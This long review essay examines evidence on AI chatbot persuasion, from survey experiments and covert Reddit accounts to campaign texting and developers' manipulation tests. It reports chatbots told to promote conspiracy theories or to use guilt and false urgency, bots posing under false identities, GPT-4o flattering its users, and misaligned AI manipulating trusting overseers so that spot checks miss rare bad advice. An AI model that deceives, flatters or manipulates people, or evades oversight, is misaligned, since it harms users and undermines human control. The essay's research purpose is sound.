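Telling the chatbot to use only accurate arguments cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, and barely affected its success in arguing against them. Some of the reduction came from conversations in which the chatbot ended up arguing against the theory. When it did promote the theory, it could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

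Of four newer models also tested, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted conspiracy theories successfully, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them even when told to promote them. People were more cautious in public than in private. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it and rose by at most about 9 points after a chatbot promoted it, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

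### Warnings and disclosure

None of these participants knew the chatbot's instructions, whereas the judge in *Bayesian Persuasion* knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing. Two trials in 2026 tested what happens when people have some of that knowledge.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some people a short warning that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48 percent without significantly reducing trust in AI in general. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable further difference.

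The warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 48 percent. The chatbot usually argued against the person's initial opinion, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer the same question twice. A warning can't prevent that drift, but the researchers counted it as persuasion when they calculated the reduction.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared three groups totaling 1,500 British adults. The chatbot shifted opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent label stating that it was an AI. The similarity isn't surprising, because 98 percent of the people who saw no label already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its purpose, and their opinions shifted by only 6.3 points.

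Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. That kind of disclosure made no difference in this experiment, but the fuller disclosure reduced persuasion by nearly seven points. Based on the trend line in the *Science* study, a model would need about 19,000 times as much computing power to gain that much.

People who knew the chatbot's goal still moved towards its position. Ideal Bayesian listeners who correctly anticipated the strength of its case would not have moved on average. Either people did not discount the arguments enough, or the arguments were better than they expected.

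A warning may also lose its effect once people have seen it many times, and a dishonest campaign would not publish its instructions. These trials have not shown whether warnings make people more discerning. Warnings might make an accurate chatbot less persuasive to the same degree.

### The rating scale and the mind

Some of the limits in these results come from the 0–100 scale. In the debater study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the policy and 3.7 among people who started out fairly supportive, perhaps partly because the supporters had less room to move up the scale.

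The 0-to-100 belief scale may also have exaggerated truth's advantage in the conspiracy experiments. Sixteen percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against a theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for one. Costello and colleagues interpret this as a possible advantage for truth when people change their minds dramatically. But the average starting belief was 55, and the published effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11. If starting beliefs followed a bell curve, about a third of people started above 60 and could not have risen by 40 points, while only about a tenth started below 40 and could not have fallen that far. This explains only part of the difference.

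The scale's upper limit doesn't explain why the average shift is so modest. Someone who starts at 55 can rise by 45 points, and the chatbot produced less than a third of that. People may have had strong reasons for their prior views, the arguments may have been weak, or the conversation may have been too short.

If the mind limited persuasion, more strongly optimized content would eventually stop producing larger shifts in belief, even among people whose ratings still had plenty of room to move. There is a weak hint of this in the single-message study, but not in the conversation studies. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o moved people by 12 or 13 points in either direction, while Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved them by between 16 and 25. The experiments differed in some details, but GPT-4o had evidently not reached the limit.

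Any such limit probably varies from person to person. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether a chatbot argued for or against it. The gap was about 17 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39 in the most persuadable. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in both directions, but frequent users of AI were harder. Age, religion and political views made no reliable difference.

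## AI persuasion outside the survey experiment

Nearly everyone in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes in a conversation that researchers had set up. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what a persuasive chatbot achieves when people use it for whatever they like. The eight-week experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

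One group used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy, but only when the topic arose naturally. A second group used the chatbot without this modification. A third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

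If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations, and adjusting for people's starting opinions would narrow it. So the quiet arguments may have had no effect, and even at the upper end of the margin of error, their effect would be a third of the open conversation's.

The simplest explanation for the gap is that the topic seldom came up. People mostly ask chatbots for help with practical tasks, and few of those involve economic policy. If the quiet version was as persuasive as the open conversation whenever someone discussed the policy, and the effect lasted, the result would imply that only about one person in eleven discussed it in eight weeks.

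Other differences probably contributed. A chatbot with a hidden purpose has to answer the user's question, which leaves less room for arguments. Some of the covert arguments may have come weeks before the final survey, and the effects of paid conversations fade a lot within a month. Participants can also more easily guess which answer the researchers want when the conversation is openly persuasive. Kalla's experiment can't separate these explanations because the two treatments differed in all these ways. A follow-up could have the chatbot raise the policy at random times and record how many users change the subject.

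Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for a chatbot that waits to be asked about one policy. But a company could also make its chatbot bring up politics unprompted, or slant its answers on fifty issues. This would give it many more chances to persuade users, though they would also have more chances to notice.

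### Campaign texts and phone calls

Political campaigns have to start the conversation themselves. In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns, including that of the West Virginia Democrat Ace Parsi, used AI chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes chatbots that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

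Tadepalli cites one campaign in which only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters responded, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. So for every 100,000 voters targeted, between 170 and 340 stayed that long.

Those figures don't measure how many people changed their minds. Someone can leave a text exchange open for an hour and send only three messages, and a person who chats happily with a candidate's bot may already support the candidate. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the political texting business expect AI to be revolutionary, while others consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

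Campaigns may also lose goodwill by using AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most experiments make participants see the message and don't account for whether people consider this kind of outreach legitimate. They studied how 1,800 people in the United States and Britain judge it, and describe penalties both for trying to persuade and for using AI. Voters who resent a message can ignore it, which participants in a paid conversation can't easily do.

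AI can also persuade by telephone. *The sound of persuasion*, published in *PNAS*, reports an experiment in which about 4,300 Americans spoke by phone with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. All the agents had the same instructions, but the researchers randomly gave them a male- or female-sounding voice. Earlier studies had found gender gaps in persuasion but couldn't easily separate the effect of the voice from differences in what men and women say.

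Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of the experiment, reports that the two voices were about equally persuasive and that the outcome depended on the topic and the person. A campaign would therefore gain little by choosing one voice over the other for everybody. But the researchers had arranged these conversations, so the experiment is evidence about what a call can do once someone is talking. A campaign would also need to know how many people hang up on an AI.

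### Covert accounts

On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts there. This seems to be the experiment behind the 98th-percentile ranking that Linch cites. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the 1,532 comments that the forum's moderators later released.

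The accounts' replies were a serious attempt at optimization. For each post, the system generated 16 replies, and a language model chose which one to publish by comparing them in a tournament. If the drafts were independent and the judge were perfect, the chosen reply would be about 1.8 standard deviations above average. In one version, other models first predicted the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from past posts. Another version used GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had changed someone's view.

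Users on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind. The accounts publicly received between 6 and 12 deltas each. If that range covers all 33 accounts in the archive, they earned roughly 200 to 400 deltas, or one for every four to eight comments. A delta can mark a small change of mind and doesn't show whether the change lasted. Still, nobody paid these users to talk to an AI, and some said publicly that it had changed their view.

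The AI claimed an invented identity, such as trauma counsellor or immigrant, in 43 percent of its comments and appealed to personal experience in 65 percent. It cited outside sources in three quarters of them. It disagreed or made a correction in 93 percent, although it also conceded something or found common ground in 73 percent. The AI claimed authority more often, was more adversarial and relied more on citations than people who wrote counter-arguments on the forum.

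Jaidka and Ahmed counted these tactics but did not test which ones worked. The archive doesn't identify the model or treatment behind each comment, so it can't show whether personal targeting earned more deltas. The researchers who ran the experiment told the moderators about it only after it had ended. After the moderators made it public, Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level".

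Governments and their contractors have had much less success with covert AI accounts, at least in the known cases. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

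The reports are better evidence about failures than about successes. OpenAI can describe only the operations it detects, and a successful one may be harder to find or may run on another company's model. The first report predates the strongest persuaders by about two years. A low score means few people saw or shared the posts, but it is weak evidence of how persuasive they would have been to a larger audience.

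The AI accounts on Reddit entered a forum full of people who had asked for counter-arguments. The influence operations had to find an audience.

### Reach times effect

A persuader's total influence can be written as a product of four factors:

$$I = N \times g \times e \times s.$$

N is the number of people reached, g is the share of them who engage, e is the average effect of a conversation, and s is the share of that effect that lasts. The factors multiply, so a very small value for any one keeps the total small even when the others are large.

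In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) measured both how much a chatbot changed people's views and how many people would talk to one. In one of their survey experiments, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. The researchers also bought ads through Meta, Facebook's parent company, offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (just under 0.9 percent) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot.

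They then imagined showing the ad to 130 million people, about half of American adults. At the same response rate, about 1.15 million would have a conversation. Immediately afterwards, 150,000 more people would support the policy, and about 57,000 would still do so five weeks later. The table gives the lasting gain if one or two factors change.

| Scenario for 130 million people | Additional supporters |
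|---|---|
| Measured values | 57,000 |
| The conversation is twice as persuasive | 115,000 |
| The effect doesn't fade | 150,000 |
| Every conversation wins a permanent supporter | 1.15 million |
| Everyone who sees the ad has a conversation | 6.5 million |

Low engagement is clearly what limits the total. At the same low engagement, a chatbot that permanently converted everyone it talked to would gain less than a fifth as many supporters as the existing chatbot would if everybody talked to it. Using the texting campaign's 1.7 percent reply rate instead would raise the first figure only to about 110,000.

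Even 57,000 is probably too high. The researchers assumed that people who respond to an ad are as persuadable as survey participants, but in the transcripts the survey participants seemed more persuadable or more willing to engage. Ads from a university may also get more responses than ads from a political campaign. If the effect shrinks to about 1.9 points after several months, as Hackenburg and colleagues found for a stronger AI, the total falls to around 22,000.

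*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) uses the same multiplication to make a more general argument. High-exposure content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely that many times as persuasive as an average one. An average message that many people see therefore usually has more total effect than a highly persuasive one with a typical audience.

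If the effects of the single AI messages in Hackenburg's study of model size follow a bell curve, the best of a thousand would shift opinion by about 17 points, three times the average. Exposure has a much heavier tail, meaning that a few messages reach far more people than the average message does. Someone who wants more total influence will therefore usually gain more by looking for a larger audience than a better message.

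Exposure, however, depends on the choices of people and companies, and it can be optimized too. A persuasive message may spread further because people share it, and a platform's recommender can give one message a thousand times the audience of another. Exposures also differ in how much attention they involve. A million people scrolling past a post give it far less attention than a million people give to a ten-minute conversation.

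### The cost of a persuaded voter

Campaigns can buy attention, so cost is another way to compare the factors. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people to talk to a chatbot. Meta ads that offered participants no payment led to 55 conversations at $3.68 each. With the $1 offer, a conversation cost $2.64, and on Prolific, a paid survey site, it cost about $2.39. Dividing these costs by the lasting effect of 5 percentage points gives $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

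Running the language model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. In the unpaid ad campaign, nearly 99 percent of the money went to getting people to talk to the chatbot. Cheaper AI would therefore barely reduce the cost of a given amount of persuasion, but doubling the chatbot's effect would halve it.

For comparison, the researchers estimated that an ordinary campaign ad costs $100 per persuaded voter. Simon and others have quoted these figures as a sign that AI persuasion is already cheaper, but the comparison assumes that the chatbot would keep 100 percent of its survey effect outside the survey, and the ad only 1 percent. The team had asked 12 experts how much of an ad's survey effect would survive on YouTube, where viewers can't skip the ad but needn't pay attention. The median answer was 14 percent, and the team used the lowest, 1 percent.

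The next table applies the same discount to both. It assumes, as the researchers did, that an ad costs $50 per thousand viewings.

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Ad, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |
| 14 percent | $7 | $340–530 |
| 100 percent | $1 | $48–74 |

The published comparison takes the ad's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. The chatbot's effect should probably be discounted less, since someone typing replies must be paying some attention. But with the experts' median estimate for ads, the chatbot would cost about seven to ten times as much per voter as the ad, even if its effect were as large outside the survey as in it. The researchers presented their numbers as a bounding exercise and acknowledged both assumptions.

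Campaigns would also run out of people to talk to. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 lasting supporters. YouTube estimates that a month of ads could reach 42 million people. Even under the pessimistic 1 percent assumption, those ads would gain 21,000 lasting supporters.

In the 2025 study, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than the ads. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Greater persuasiveness raises e in the formula, but it has no effect on people who never start a conversation with a chatbot.

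### Does laboratory persuasion carry over?

Tadepalli draws a stronger conclusion from the field evidence, that success at persuasion in studies does not carry over to the real world. Every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if they were as persuasive as the studies suggest, we should be able to see the results by now.

Tadepalli explains the missing results by describing experiments as "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, and their willingness to take part suggests that they don't hold their views very strongly. The AI can write long, coherent paragraphs, and people treat it as a trusted source by default. A canvasser at the door has none of these advantages. Tadepalli thinks this matters beyond politics, because persuasion is a rare case where we can compare an AI's test results on a hard-to-score task with its performance in the world.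 If the test results mislead here, they may also mislead about tasks such as AI research.

The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that few persuasive conversations take place outside experiments, which the texting campaign, the Meta ads and probably Kalla's quiet chatbot all support. The second, which has thinner evidence, is that the conversations that do take place have much less effect than those in a study. The Meta transcripts suggest that some of the effect disappears, but the Reddit accounts changed people's stated views without paying anyone. However, those people were unusually open to argument, and the accounts used false identities.

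Tadepalli's evidence from the midterms is weak on both points. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, and Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that. Republicans lost badly, and polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing towards Republicans that the polls partly missed.

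In the experiments, AI had an advantage in long conversations, which an AI-generated ad doesn't offer. For someone making a video, AI's main benefit may be that it costs less. Voters whom the ads persuaded early would also have told the pollsters, so their votes wouldn't have appeared as a polling error. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, because there was no control group.

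Given the laboratory results and how few people engage, the expected effect is also far too small to see in an election result. In the calculation for 130 million people, the lasting gain was 57,000 supporters, or 0.04 percentage points. The polling error in key races was about a hundred times that. The midterms are still evidence against the idea that AI can already swing a national vote by several points.

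Tadepalli also asks whether readers have seen any effective AI persuasion online. Tadepalli's example is a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. The Midas Project uncovered the network, and Tadepalli doubts that it changed anyone's mind. That may be true, but clumsy accounts are the ones people tend to notice. The Zurich accounts posted on Reddit for about four months, and the public learned what they were only because the researchers told the moderators.

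Campaigns were still experimenting with AI texting in 2026, so the 1.7 percent reply rate may rise with practice, but ordinary tuning would probably raise it only slightly. When Meta trained a model to write better ads, clicks rose by 6.7 percent, and the same relative gain would raise the reply rate from 1.7 to 1.8 percent. A much larger increase would probably require a different channel, such as an app that people already open every day.

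Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the case of an AI that controls a platform's recommendations. The attention bottleneck is weakest there, because people already spend more than two hours a day on social media. A widely used assistant has a similar advantage. Suppose the 130 million people in the earlier calculation all used a chatbot like Kalla's quiet version, and it argued for the same side with everyone. If half already agreed and the other half moved by 1 percentage point, that side would gain 650,000 supporters, 11 times the gain from the ad campaign. The experiment may not have been able to distinguish a 1-point effect from zero.

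Kalla's result also shows that having someone's attention isn't enough to change their views. People used the chatbot for eight weeks and hardly changed theirs, probably because they were mostly paying attention to something else. The situation is different when users raise the political question themselves, and campaigns have already begun to compete over the answers. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a group that supports liberal candidates, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them.

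CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) concludes that ChatGPT's answers to election questions depend on who is asking. Just before the midterms, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states to put the same questions, including requests for voting advice, to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated the partisan slant of every answer.

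The audit measured what ChatGPT said, not whether it changed anyone's vote. But a person who asks for voting advice has chosen both the topic and the adviser, so the effect could be closer to that of Kalla's open conversation than the quiet one. A company that slanted such answers would also risk discovery, because anyone can ask the same questions and compare the replies, as the Princeton audit did in four days.

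## What the evidence means for fears of manipulative AI

People who warn about manipulative AI have several dangers in mind. AI might shift the opinions of whole populations, win over a few powerful people, make its users dependent, control what people see, or badly harm a susceptible minority. Each danger depends on a different relationship between how strongly content is optimized and how much it affects people, so a limit that rules out one may not rule out the others.

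### Changing many minds

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) gave an early account of the first danger and a reason to doubt it. Our ancestors gained a lot by manipulating one another and by resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy ways for an untrusted stranger to change someone's mind quickly. Political loyalties do seem hard to shift, since only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

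But Barnes thinks time is the main limit on persuasion. Friends and partners probably influence people's views much more than campaigns do. A campaign can't give every voter a friend, but an AI could spend hours with each of them. The effect on opinion could keep growing with hours of contact, even if single conversations never became more persuasive. In Kalla's eight-week experiment, covert arguments had almost no effect, but people probably spent very little of that time discussing the policy.

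Barnes describes another danger that a fairly low ceiling on persuasion would not prevent. An ideology lasts partly because its members stay and pass it on to their children, and persuasive AI could make both more likely. If 70 percent of each generation kept their parents' ideology and nobody joined from outside, 17 percent of the descendants would still hold it after five generations. If AI tutors and companions raised the rate to 90 percent, 59 percent would. Barnes fears that society could end up with isolated groups that cannot cooperate.

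No published experiment has searched for persuasive content as extensively as a rich organization could. Barnes calculated that, at $20 an hour, $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute chats with people who report their opinions afterwards. Hackenburg's team trained its reward model on less than 0.2% as many chats. But more data would not solve every problem because, as Barnes points out, what people say right after a chat is a poor proxy for a lasting change in how they act.

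### Winning over a few powerful people

Someone who wants to influence an institution may need to persuade only a handful of people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that the leaders of AI companies would be the first and most obvious targets. They may also be unusually susceptible, because people who get such jobs tend to expect AI to turn out well and people are biased towards things they helped create. This is plausible, but I know of no measurement of how persuadable they are, and many have advisers and rivals who would argue back.

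For this danger, the average effect on the public matters less than the largest effect an AI could have on any one of a few particular people after working with them for months.

A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, may not need a specially optimized message to manipulate people. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people will have good reasons to trust a very capable AI, so the usual picture of a salesman's pitch is wrong. The danger is that they won't notice when one piece of its advice is bad.

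The limit in *Bayesian Persuasion* does little to protect someone who has found an AI right hundreds of times and has stopped asking how it chooses what to say. If that person checks a random 10 percent of its recommendations, and a check always exposes a bad one, they have a 10 percent chance of catching a single bad recommendation and an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 bad ones. Spot checks are therefore much less likely to expose rare manipulation than frequent manipulation.

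In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen describes influence over humans as a weak link in many other AI risks, such as an AI escaping human control. An institution can reduce this risk by requiring several people to approve important decisions. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of misleading each of three people, and their errors are independent, it has a 0.1 percent chance of misleading all three. If all three rely on the same AI for advice, that chance could be as high as 10 percent.

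### Dependence on companions and assistants

Barnes also described two moderately persuasive products. The first is a companion that has a 50% chance of forming an emotional bond with a given user within months, and then influences that user's opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. The second is an assistant that proves reliable on questions people can check, so they come to trust it on questions they can't check and let it filter their news.

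Barnes gave each product a 30 percent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans. A more extreme version, which wins people's trust even after a warning that it may be lying, got 15 percent. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up".

Dependence requires a lasting response, but not a very strong one. The evidence from companion chatbots is mixed, because people's enjoyment of the warm versions faded while their sadness at stopping grew. But the trials did not test whether a chatbot can steer the opinions of people who are attached to it. Researchers could test this by letting people use a companion for six months, having it argue for a randomly chosen side of a minor issue, and comparing its effect on their opinions with the effect of the same arguments from an unfamiliar chatbot.

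A company could create this kind of influence without meaning to. Barnes warned in 2021 that training AI on customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce their misconceptions. Four years later, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users, much as Barnes had warned.

### Controlling what people see

An assistant or feed that selects information can mislead people without any false or unusually persuasive content. Suppose ten equally good studies bear on a claim, five for it and five against, and each should double or halve a reader's odds that the claim is true. A reader who starts at even odds and sees all ten ends at even odds. If the feed leaves out one unfavourable study, the odds become 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. If it leaves out all five, they become 32 to 1, or 97 percent.

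The relevant question is therefore how much someone can shift belief by controlling a larger share of the evidence. A ceiling on the persuasiveness of each item wouldn't limit that shift much, but suspicion and other sources of information would. A reader who knew that the feed was hiding every unfavourable study would learn nothing from the five favourable ones.

Real readers may change their beliefs much less than this ideal reader. Switching Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed produced no detectable change in their political attitudes, but Meta normally ranks posts for engagement, so the experiment can't show what a feed designed to change opinions would do.

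### What counts as superpersuasion

People often discuss these dangers as "superpersuasion", meaning AI persuasion far beyond any human's. Those who expect it point out that most skills have high ceilings, and that some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders are remarkably persuasive to some listeners. They argue that an AI that could imitate all of them, and choose the right one for each listener, would outdo any single human.

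Sceptics answer that famous leaders may simply have been the right people at the right moment, and that salespeople succeed largely by finding willing customers and trying often. It is harder to keep improving at persuasion than at chess, which has fixed rules and clear feedback. Persuaders get noisy feedback from people who are hard to predict, resist being pushed, and also hear opposing arguments.

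Combining many styles of persuasion reaches more people only if the styles work on different people. Suppose there are 30 styles and each works on 5 percent of the population. If susceptibility to each style is independent, 79 percent of people are open to at least one. If the same 5 percent fall for all of them, the combination still works on only 5 percent.

The experiments suggest considerable overlap in the people whom different persuaders can sway. Costello's team found that some people were easier to persuade whichever side the chatbot took, and in Hackenburg's debater study, neither style nor individual talent made much difference. But both studies used typed conversations with strangers, which would put a cult leader at a disadvantage. A direct test would have the same people talk to several very different persuaders about similar issues.

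Much of the remaining disagreement is about definitions. The evidence looks very different depending on what someone means by the word.

| Possible meaning of "superpersuasion" | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Changing more minds than expert humans in a typed conversation | AI has already done this |
| Convincing almost anyone of almost anything with words alone | No experiment has come close |
| Getting people to act by any means, including threats and bribes | The persuasion experiments tested some deception, but no threats or bribes |
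| Earning so much trust that people stop checking its advice | No direct test over months or years |

Threats and bribes work on some people, but a million dollars is just as tempting from a human as from an AI. A test of persuasion that counts bribery may so measure a persuader's budget more than its skill. An AI could still have an advantage if it were better at finding out what each person wants or fears. A fair comparison would give the AI and a human the same money and information.

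Trust raises a similar problem. One commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* agreed that people would be strongly tempted to defer to a sufficiently capable AI on every question of strategy, but attributed this to the AI's competence and objected to calling it persuasion. The disagreement is largely about what to call the danger.

### Average effects and worst cases

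An average effect of 2 points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved by 2 points, or that one person in 25 moved by 50 points and nobody else moved. The second case would be easy to miss, because if people's answers normally had a standard deviation of 25 points, those few large shifts would typically raise it only to about 27.

Gambling losses show that responses can be this unequal. The average user's curve is almost irrelevant to harm among a susceptible minority, because a product can do serious damage if the curve is steep for a few people. Gausen mentions reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy beliefs linked to AI's influence, but adds that researchers still understand the causal links poorly.

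Trials are usually too small to rule out rare harms. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is about $e^{-pn}$, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, 100,000 out of 100 million users would be harmed.

Small effects can also accumulate. Suppose a chatbot moves someone's opinion by a points every day, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next day. The total then approaches

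$$\frac{a}{1-r}.$$

About 40 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained after a month. If the effect faded at a steady rate, about 97 percent of it carried over from each day to the next (r = 0.97). At that rate, daily shifts of 0.2 points would add up to a total that levels off at about 6.6 points. This assumes that the chatbot is as persuasive on the hundredth day as on the first, which nobody has shown. Yet a single-session experiment would need roughly 245,000 people per group to reliably detect a shift of 0.2 points, if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers didn't adjust for starting opinions.

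Close decisions also magnify modest effects. If five officials vote independently, decide by majority, and each have a 50 percent chance of voting yes, a proposal passes half the time. Raising each official's chance to 60 percent makes it pass 68 percent of the time. If the officials are mostly opposed, and their chances of voting yes rise from 10 to 20 percent, the proposal's chance of passing rises only from about 1 to 6 percent.

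These calculations show that large hidden effects could exist even when the average effect is low. They are not evidence that such effects do exist, and anyone who claims they do still has to find them.

### How companies test for manipulation

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list of severe AI risks in September 2025. It told Axios that it had developed new tests, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets a "critical capability level" for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

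Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and attaches no number to it. It recommends only moderate security against theft of a model that reaches the level, because it expects the harm to develop slowly and thinks society could defend itself. This reasoning makes sense for an obvious propaganda campaign, but people may not notice slow harm until it is widespread. The 2026 version also introduced lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. There is one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but none yet for manipulation.

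*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's human studies of Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal. The researchers told half of these chatbots to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency, and told the other half not to deceive people.

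Afterwards, participants could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus. The table compares the chatbots with the cards.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became surer of their view | Both chatbots did better | Both did better, the manipulative one most | The non-manipulative chatbot did worse |
| Switched sides | Both did better | Both did better | Only the manipulative one did better |
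| Agreed in principle to act | Both did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Committed money | No clear difference | Both did better | No clear difference |

In the policy conversations, the chatbots told to manipulate used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of replies, compared with 8.8 percent for the others, but they were no more successful. People were less likely to change their minds when the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it disparaged a group of people. These are only correlations. Appeals to fear may put people off, or the chatbot may use them when someone is already resisting.

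Results for participants in India also differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a ceiling found in one country or subject may not hold in another. The chatbots' effects may also look smaller because they were compared with one-sided cards rather than neutral information.

The studies mostly measure typical responses. Akbulut and colleagues did not test highly personalized manipulation of vulnerable people, or effects on whole societies. About 6,700 participants talked to a chatbot, so even if none had been seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could still have been about one in 2,200. King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that the results do not necessarily predict behaviour outside the laboratory. The company is exploring how to study deeply held beliefs ethically, and plans to test audio, video and AI agents.

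Other developers also assess this risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons and cybersecurity. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, includes persuasion and manipulation among seven critical risk areas.

OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from advanced models. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The revised framework focuses on harms that are severe and either sudden or irreversible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind thus seem to agree that manipulation would do its damage slowly, but Google DeepMind kept a threshold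 for it anyway.

### What governments look for

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A test based on harm suits the danger to a susceptible minority better than one based on average persuasion, because the harm need not affect most users, though it may be difficult to prove that a chatbot caused the harm.

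The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. OpenAI signed the code a few months after dropping persuasion from its own framework, so it has agreed to consider the risk anyway.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that regulators and companies should not judge manipulation by its outcomes alone, because manipulative tactics wrong people even when they fail. But counting tactics can also miss ways that chatbots mislead people. A chatbot that makes many claims, many of them false, as some in Hackenburg's study did, could mislead a lot of people without appealing to guilt or fear.

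The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio published in February, took a middle position. It found that AI-generated content can match human writing at changing beliefs in experiments, and that people have used AI for manipulation in the real world, though not yet widely. The study in which AI beat champion debaters came out later, but it measured persuasion in arranged conversations, so it gives no reason to revise the finding about real-world use.
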